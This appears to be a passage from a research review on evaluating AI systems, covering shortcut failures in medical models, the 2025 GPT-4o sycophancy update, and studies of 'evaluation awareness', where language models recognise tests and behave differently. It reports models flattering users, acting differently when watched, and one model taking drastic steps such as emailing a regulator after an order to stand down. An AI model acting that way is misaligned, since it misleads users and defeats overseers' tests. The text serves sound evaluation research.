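Learning the hidden goal from behaviour requires its own assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents whose average shortfall shrinks to zero as they learn. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each state, not how they rank the others. An observer can estimate the whole goal if the agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones in a known way, because the mistakes then carry information. A deployed agent that always picks its preferred action provides no such information.

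Knowledge of causal structure makes the bounds tighter. Suppose that, among patients with the same exercise habits, no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Since treatment 1 worked for every recorded patient with $Z = 1$, it will then work for everyone once the drug fixes $Z$ at 1. Suppose also that half of the recorded patients with $Z = 1$ exercised, and that treatment 0 worked for 60% of those who did and 40% of those who did not. At most 80% of patients in the new environment exercise (the recorded 20% plus all of the 60% without evidence), so treatment 0 works for at most

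$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 56\%$$

The lowest gap for treatment 1 rises from $-0.4$ to $+0.44$, which lets the evaluator rule out treatment 0. The agent's world model must include the same causal assumption, so somebody may have to tell the agent about it.

### Worst cases and typical agents

A negative lower bound means that some compatible world model would reverse the agent's preference, but it does not show how likely the agent is to have such a model. If an evaluator of the medical agent considers every success rate among the 60% without evidence equally likely, independently for each treatment, they would calculate a 78% chance that the agent prefers treatment 1. That figure depends entirely on the assumed probabilities, which the bounds do not require. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds' lack of probabilities is a possible limitation.

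Experiments with trained agents suggest that typical behaviour can be much more regular than the worst case. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some with a second object as the goal in a later stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The training reward did not determine these preferences. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score $s$ and modelled the probability that the agent prefers object A to object B as

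$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time.

This result does not contradict the theorems, because training may rarely produce some of the world models or goals that fit the data. It also relied on watching each agent in many new environments, so it does not show that behaviour in the training maze is enough. The agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second, so an evaluator who assumed the latest reward was the agent's goal would have made mistakes. Brown and Young also predicted preferences from the sequence of training goals alone, but an evaluator with only black-box access may not know that sequence.

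The strength of an impossibility result depends on which hypotheses it allows. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that finite tests may be unable to establish whether a model is aligned. It allows hypotheses that agree on every tested case but differ elsewhere, so its conclusion follows almost directly from its premise. Bellot and colleagues allow only grounded agents that maximise a known score, so they can rule out some choices, but their assumptions are harder to justify. As with Lu and colleagues' certificates, evidence of grounding must come partly from outside the agent's choices.

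Like the theorem on recovering a causal model, these theorems assume that the agent knows about the shift. If nobody tells the medical agent about the second drug and its inputs do not reveal it, the agent will keep prescribing treatment 1. The evaluator can predict this without using any bound, although treatment 1 may no longer be the better choice.

Bellot and colleagues calculated their numbers for the hypothetical medical agent, and a language-model agent would fit the assumptions less well. The theory requires one stable goal and one consistent world model, and it excludes feedback, such as an agent's trades changing the prices it later sees. A developer may have trained an agent never to take certain actions, whatever their expected score. An evaluator could then rule out an action that the theorems leave open, provided the training holds in the new environment. Bellot and colleagues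 mention that an evaluator could ask a language model what it would do, but warn that its answer may not match its actions.

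## Failures when deployment differs from the test

Hospitals and software companies have deployed many AI systems that had tested well, and some did much worse in use than the tests suggested. In some cases the inputs had changed, or a shortcut the system relied on no longer predicted the right answer. In others the test had left out the people who would use the system, or had measured something other than what mattered to them. Evaluators could have found most of these failures beforehand with experiments that were already available.

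### Inputs that the test did not cover

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks to name the object in a photograph, varying only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's rank on the ordinary photographs was almost unrelated to its rank on the pixelated ones.

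D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many systems that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. The training data give no reason to prefer one of these systems, so which one the developer gets depends on chance. Larger networks trained on much more data were more accurate but had the same problem. The standard deviation of accuracy across these networks was 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

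The researchers found a similar effect in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in some of their random starting weights. Two of these were almost identically calibrated on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth. Exposing this took 287 photographs from the fifth camera type. Anyone planning to use the system in many clinics would expect to encounter unfamiliar cameras and could foresee the need for this small test.

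A good result on the fifth camera applies only to the version that achieved it, so an evaluator has to repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the system, even if its accuracy on the original data stays the same. The straight-line method of Miller and colleagues would not replace this retesting, because it predicts the same accuracy after the shift for every system with the same original accuracy.

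Underspecification differs from what D'Amour and colleagues call *structural* failure, in which a system can get the best test score only by using a feature that will be missing or misleading in deployment. They cite a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining with another seed would not help, because the most accurate networks on that test would all use the ink.

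### A shortcut that held only in the original hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented a shortcut of this kind in chest X-rays. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both and on images from Indiana. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

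The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two original sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the higher figure probably came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, and a second network could tell the two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time. One clue to the source was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right.

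Zech and colleagues also calculated the AUC of a program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. The AUC is the average of the two shares:

$$\frac{0.92 + 0.80}{2} = 0.86$$

To test whether the unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem, they assembled five sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources.

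| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at the original sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original sources. As the rates moved apart, its results improved at the original sources and got worse in Indiana.

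This experiment changes the training data, so only somebody who can retrain the system can run it. An outside evaluator could have scored the two sources separately, which needs no new images. The original network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so neither source alone came near the combined 0.931. The result in Indiana was no worse than these. The combined test had overstated the network's ability to recognise pneumonia, and the separate scores would have given a better forecast. (The Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% interval there runs from 0.745 to 0.885.)

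Editing the images would have been less effective, because covering the metal token would not have hidden the source. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source.

Shortcuts within one hospital are easier to miss. A network could distinguish every inpatient scan at Mount Sinai from the emergency department scans, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues had to look through the images to find out how the two groups differed. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with the colours inverted. An evaluator who recorded the department for each scan could have compared results between departments without knowing about the inversion.

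A later X-ray study also found that results at one institution may not last. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network that identifies COVID-19. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set of patients but 0.67 on a second set, which came from the same institution and extended almost a year further into the pandemic.

### Tests without the people who use the system

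A test can use realistic cases but leave out the person who has to describe them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this omission matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to name the relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

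When the models received the full scenarios without a user, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

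The transcripts show two places where information was lost. The first loss occurred before the model answered:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. A second problem arose when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The users' final lists were only slightly better, with 38.7% correct.

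Standard tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while its users scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of conversations, but how well they did on a given scenario had no clear relation to how well real people did.

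An evaluator could have found the first loss with a paired-input test, by giving a model the full scenario and then only the few symptoms a patient might mention first. Finding the second loss requires human participants, because it depends on which suggestions they believe. Both conditions were foreseeable because the intended users were members of the public.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Their participants were imagining an illness, and real patients may describe their own symptoms better, or worse if they are under stress. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but do not know whether people using those models will also do better.

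Including users in a test can also change which outcome an evaluator should measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with access to GPT-4 did better in practice sessions, but after losing access they did worse than students who had never had it. An evaluator who measured only their practice work would have favoured a system that left them less able to work alone. A version with safeguards for tutoring largely avoided this harm.

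### Three definitions of sepsis

Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to US hospitals, offers a model that warns staff about sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reported that Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

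The two analyses defined sepsis and its onset differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to identify sepsis, which he considers imprecise. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, since a warning is of little use by then. Because both the hospital and the definition had changed, the 2021 result is not enough to determine how much each contributed to the gap.

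Two 2026 studies of the model's second version help separate these factors. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) kept the model and patients the same and changed only the definition of sepsis. The data covered 198,494 encounters at a group of hospitals in and around Boston.

| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUC | Average precision |
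|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all alarm thresholds. The model had its highest AUC under SEP-1. Its average precision was highest under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train it, partly because sepsis is more common under that definition. Changing the definition alone moved the AUC by 0.09. The gap in 2021 was 0.13 to 0.20, so the definition could plausibly explain a good part of it, although the 2021 study compared other definitions and an older model.

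*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) instead used the same definition across four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. Epic's figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, were therefore a much better guide than its earlier ones. The results still varied, even though each health system had adjusted the second version to its own past patients. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis.

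These AUCs count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse has to decide whether to act on a particular score. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed later in the stay, the AUC at Emory fell from 0.90 to 0.76.

Using the model can affect the measurement of its accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. An alarm that prompts these orders can therefore make its prediction appear correct. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the second version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

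Hospitals could have tested the first version before relying on it by letting it produce scores that clinicians did not see, as Dutta and colleagues did with the second, and comparing the scores with a clinical definition. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could partly reflect that a doctor already suspected an infection. A paired-input test, which would have removed these orders from a copy of each record, would have shown how much the score depended on them.

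### User approval and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o failed even though the company had tried it on real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

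The update had done well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use stored prompts to test areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, with further checks on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

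None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test used real people with their own questions, so it may have been a fair measure of approval, but people can approve of a model because it flatters them. OpenAI had also trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which reflect the same kind of approval that the test measured. The test was therefore unlikely to reveal that approval was the wrong target.

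A paired-input test could have measured sycophancy directly. An evaluator could describe the same plan twice, once as a user who loves it and once as a user who doubts it, and check whether the model's verdict follows the user's opinion. Comparing the old and new versions on these pairs would show whether the update had made sycophancy worse. Nobody ran this test, even though OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and discouraged it in its published rules for model behaviour.

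OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. A factorial experiment could test this explanation, but only if it measured sycophancy. The company's account includes no scores, so outsiders cannot judge how good the original results were.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when it cannot measure them precisely and users like the model. It also gives more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, runs an early trial with volunteers.

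### Conditions that nobody could have listed

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alarms from Epic's sepsis model after nurses reported that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) suggests that the change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alarms can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

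Although nobody could have tested the model on COVID-19 patients before the disease existed, an evaluator could have tested some of the consequences by increasing the share of test patients with fever and low oxygen and counting the alarms. Subbaswamy and colleagues use a similar method to search for the part of a dataset on which a model performs worst. From such a test, the hospital might have learned that a wave of respiratory disease would produce more alarms than its nurses could handle, though not when a wave would come.

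The GPT-4o update is a less clear case. OpenAI says that people had used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice less often a year earlier, and that this use was not a main focus of its safety work. The company may not have foreseen how much harm sycophancy could do, but it could still have measured how sycophantic the model was.

The other failures involved cameras, hospitals, definitions and users that developers could have known about. Unforeseeable failures may be more common than these cases suggest, because researchers can most easily study conditions they can name and reproduce. For unforeseeable failures, an operator depends on noticing problems quickly and being able to switch the system off. Michigan learned of its problem from nurses, while OpenAI relied on user feedback and internal monitoring in the two days after the release.

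## Systems that behave differently when they recognise a test

In the hospital and chatbot failures, the system responded to a given input the same way in testing and in use. A language model that can tell a test from real use may respond differently in each. Researchers call this ability, or the tendency to use it, *evaluation awareness*. The term describes how a model sorts and responds to situations, and does not imply that the model is conscious. A model that recognises a safety test might refuse a request it would otherwise answer, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also misbehave in a simulation where its actions harm nobody, which would make it look less safe than it is.

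### A condition that tests never vary

Let $T$ be the task and $U$ a random influence. Let $R$ be 1 if the system takes the situation to be a test and 0 if it does not. Its behaviour $B$ is then

$$B = f(T, R, U)$$

If every test carries signs that the system recognises, $R$ is always 1. The evaluator then never observes $f(T, 0, U)$, however many tasks, languages and tools they try. This is a failure of overlap, like the fixed pairing of pill and floor in the original grass-and-sand maze.

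The maze experimenters could solve their problem by controlling the floor. An evaluator can control what a prompt says about testing, but not how the model interprets it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told they were in deployment still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised that figure by 13 to 27 percentage points. Evaluators can therefore add a sign of testing more easily than they can remove every sign.

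Suppose that a system fails in 1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 20% when it does not. If it recognises every test, the evaluator measures a failure rate of 1%. If it misses one test in ten, the measured rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

The rate in deployment is 20% if the system never suspects a test. Even a few unrecognised tests are still useful. If the system passes 1,000 tests and fails to recognise 100 of them, its failure rate when it suspects nothing is below about 3% with 95% confidence. This calculation requires an estimate of how many tests went unrecognised, and those tests must otherwise resemble deployment.

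### What a finite experiment can rule out

Edward Moore proved a more general limit in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He considered machines with a finite number of internal states, in which each input moves the machine to a new state and the tester sees only the outputs. For any such machine and any finite experiment, there is a different machine that would have produced the same results. One can be built by adding enough states to count the inputs, so that it copies the original until the experiment is over and then behaves differently. A finite experiment therefore cannot identify a machine whose number of states is unknown.

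A finite set of tests can be conclusive if the number of states is limited. In *conformance testing*, which engineers use for communication protocols, the tester has a specification of the correct machine and assumes that the real one has at most a fixed number of extra states. The W-method, developed in the 1970s, then produces a finite set of input sequences that exposes every incorrect machine within that limit. The tester must be able to reset the machine between sequences. Each extra state allowed multiplies the number of sequences by roughly the number of input symbols.

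A machine with ten input symbols might change its behaviour only after one particular sequence of eight. There are $10^8$, or 100 million, sequences of that length. If the specified machine has one state, the faulty one needs eight more states to keep track of the sequence, and a complete test has to try all 100 million. A tester who tries a million different sequences has a 1% chance of finding the one that triggers the change.

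A language model has no practical limit of this kind. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. But the signs of a test are not random, so evaluators can guess many of them, such as implausibly convenient tools. They can also measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real conversations.

### How well models tell tests from real use

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from deployment. Nine models classified 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as evaluation or deployment. The highest AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranked test transcripts above real ones, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

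*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction served a real need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest AUC.

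The researchers found that such figures depend on the choice of questions. A set that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and using the fixed set from the 2025 study lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. A low score may therefore mean only that the evaluator asked the wrong questions.

Li and colleagues also found that the judges responded to writing style. In a comparison of six models, every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use. Which model had written a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have had no effect. Having the judge rewrite up to nine messages at the end of each conversation did not remove the difference. They recommend taking the real conversations from the same family of models as the judge.

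The types of task differed too. About 76% of the tests were chats, compared with 56% of the real conversations, and the rest were agent sessions. A rule that called every chat a test and every agent session real would have an AUC of

$$\frac{0.76 + 0.44}{2} = 0.60$$

Many of the tests were also short questions and answers, which would make them easier to distinguish from real use. A model could do this well by recognising where the material came from, as the pneumonia network did when it identified the hospital. To find out whether a model can detect the test setting itself, an evaluator has to compare tests and real use on the same tasks.

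### The same tasks in a simulated environment

The UK's AI Security Institute made this comparison in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. To make the test more realistic, they copied the system prompt and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

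The researchers summarised tasks from records of their own staff's work with Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise. Every model in the comparison judged them more test-like than the real sessions, often because the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues conclude that their simulated environment was mostly convincing but that the tasks still revealed it was a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that awareness in open-weight models depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

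A weakness of the near-chance result is that all the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. Given what Li and colleagues found about writing style, this difference could have affected the models' answers in either direction.

### Recognising a test and mentioning it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Across the Institute's scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview said it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Without reasoning, the rates were 12.7% and 26.5%. Yet when researchers asked directly, the preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

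*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares models' outputs with their internal activations. In six open-weight models, a simple measure of the activations separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But on questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The activation measure also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The test and real prompts came from different datasets, so the measure may partly reflect differences in subject or style.

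A lack of remarks about testing is weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) searched the reasoning of two agents for references to a benchmark, test or experiment. It found none in 35,095 items for one agent and 37 in 44,240 for the other, and concluded that there was little evidence of recognition. The search could not detect recognition that the agents did not put into words.

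Frequent remarks about being tested are more informative. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often. But a model that mentions a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. Souly and colleagues often saw models raise the possibility of a test and later reason confidently as if the situation were real.

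### Experiments that change the signs of a test

An evaluator can find out whether signs of testing affect behaviour by changing only those signs and keeping the request the same. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, using 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. They put a short note before each request and gave the combined text to four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how much each note changed the refusal rate, in percentage points, compared with no note.

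| Content of the note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| The conversation is a formal, scored safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The statement about a formal test increased refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, significantly in 23. The first two notes both mention logging, so the 4.6-point difference between them is evidence that the safety review had an effect beyond that of monitoring.

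Because the requests were identical, the notes caused these changes, but it is less clear that they did so by making the models recognise a test. A note about a safety test also indicates that somebody cares about safety, which alone might make a model more cautious. The note is a compound treatment, like the politeness prefixes. The 13.8 points also do not measure the gap between an ordinary safety test and real use, because the models may have recognised a test even without a note.

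*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) used a less direct sign of test recognition. It varied how much each case looked like a fairness test while keeping the moral content and demographic details fixed. Models appeared safer when the demographic labels were explicit, though the size of the effect differed between models and groups. This supports the claim that presentation affects behaviour, but models may also find implicit labels harder to work out.

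Other evidence is only correlational. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined what Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning about potentially harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the request as a test of its abilities than as a test of its boundaries. The description may not have caused the difference, because a more obviously harmful request could prompt both the remark about boundaries and the refusal.

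Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to directly change whether it recognises a test, by adding or removing activation patterns associated with testing. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that such changes affected compliance with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker described a similar experiment by Anthropic, in which suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more.

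These results have the same problem as an edit that changes two properties of a text. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the added pattern may overlap with the model's internal pattern for refusal, so adding it could change refusals directly. The experiments show that the added pattern affects behaviour, but they do not show whether it does so by changing the model's recognition of a test or by acting directly on refusal.

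Two studies cited by Garg and colleagues found little effect. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that stated awareness had only a limited influence on behaviour. In a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance of more than one percentage point. Evaluators should therefore measure the effect for the particular model and behaviour of interest.

### Making tests harder to recognise

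*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes methods intended to make Petri's simulations more convincing. In the first, *critique refinement*, a copy of the tested model criticises each draft message or tool result before the simulation uses it. The simulating model then revises the draft, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use.

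To measure the improvement, the researchers gave the tested model one simulated and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulation half the time.

| Tested model | Simulation chosen, ordinary test | Simulation chosen, after critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
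| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helped every model, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the real transcript more than 90% of the time. The simulation is easier to spot in this comparison than it would be in an actual test, because the model sees both transcripts and knows that one is fake. But copies of the same model helped write the simulation, so its own ratings may overstate the improvement.

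The second method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding program such as Claude Code and controls what the model receives. In coding tests, DISH raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three models were not statistically significant. Adding critique refinement raised the rate for every model, and the rate for GPT-5.5 reached 9%.

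Most of these scenarios involved unusual situations, so the task could have revealed the test. To avoid this, Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulations from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each with the original. Even with the better of the two methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the simulation as the real session less than 20% of the time. The Institute's simulation had come much closer to an even split on ordinary tasks. The later experiment used both newer models and a different simulation, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. However, success with one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

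It is easier to make a model mention testing less often than to make it worse at recognising tests. With a longer version of critique refinement, the score for stated awareness in Opus 4.7 fell from 19% to under 1%, but the model still picked out the real transcript 89% of the time. Counting only a model's remarks can therefore greatly underestimate its ability to recognise a test.

Greater realism can also change what a test measures. In the more realistic tests of GPT-5.5, the score for how closely the simulations followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's score for worrying behaviour also fell, while those of the other three models rose. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after it discovered wrongdoing and received a blunt order to stand down. The realistic versions did not include this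 combination of events, so the change in its behaviour cannot be attributed to a change in test recognition.

Testers can replay recorded conversations instead of inventing a user. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models' test awareness under this method was far closer to the level seen in real traffic than their awareness in traditional tests was.

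### When real tasks raise the same suspicion

Souly and colleagues argue that recognition matters less if it comes from the task. A model that receives an unusually sensitive request in real use may also suspect a test. If it meets the same tasks in testing and in use, and suspects a test equally often in each, its behaviour in the test can still represent its behaviour in use. In the notation above, the requirement is

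$$P_{\text{test}}(R = 1 \mid T) = P_{\text{use}}(R = 1 \mid T)$$

Suppose a system fails in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test 30% of the time both in testing and in use, its failure rate is 14.3% in both, and the test result is accurate. If it suspects a test 90% of the time in testing but 30% in use, the measured failure rate is 2.9%, while the rate in use is still 14.3%.

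On this argument, the evaluator should aim to match the level of suspicion a model has in real use rather than remove it, which is more achievable for high-stakes tasks. But the two levels can differ even if the first message is identical. A long real project gives the model evidence that a simulation may not reproduce, such as colleagues' replies and working software, so its suspicion could fall in use but not in the test. Suspicion may also decline as companies give models such work more routinely.

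An operator can compare how often the model's text mentions testing in simulations and in deployment logs for the same kinds of task. Equal rates would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. For tasks that companies have not yet given to a model, there are no deployment logs to compare.

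## Forecasting behaviour in deployment and checking the forecast

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave by having it respond to recorded conversations between users and an earlier model, a method they call *deployment simulation*. They then compared the forecasts with the new model's behaviour after release.

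### Replaying recorded conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add them to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind. Its frequency in the simulated replies is the forecast.
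5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way.

In most of the experiments described so far, the evaluator kept the system fixed and changed its input. Here the input stays fixed and the system changes. Let $H$ be the conversation up to the user's latest message, $M$ the model that answers, $E$ the surrounding software and tools, and $U$ a random influence. Whether the reply contains a given misbehaviour $B$ is then

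$$B = f(M, H, E, U)$$

The intervention $do(M = \text{new})$ replaces the model for one reply and leaves $H$ as recorded. The forecast averages over the recorded openings:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_h P(B = 1 \mid do(M = \text{new}), h)\; P_{\text{old}}(h)$$

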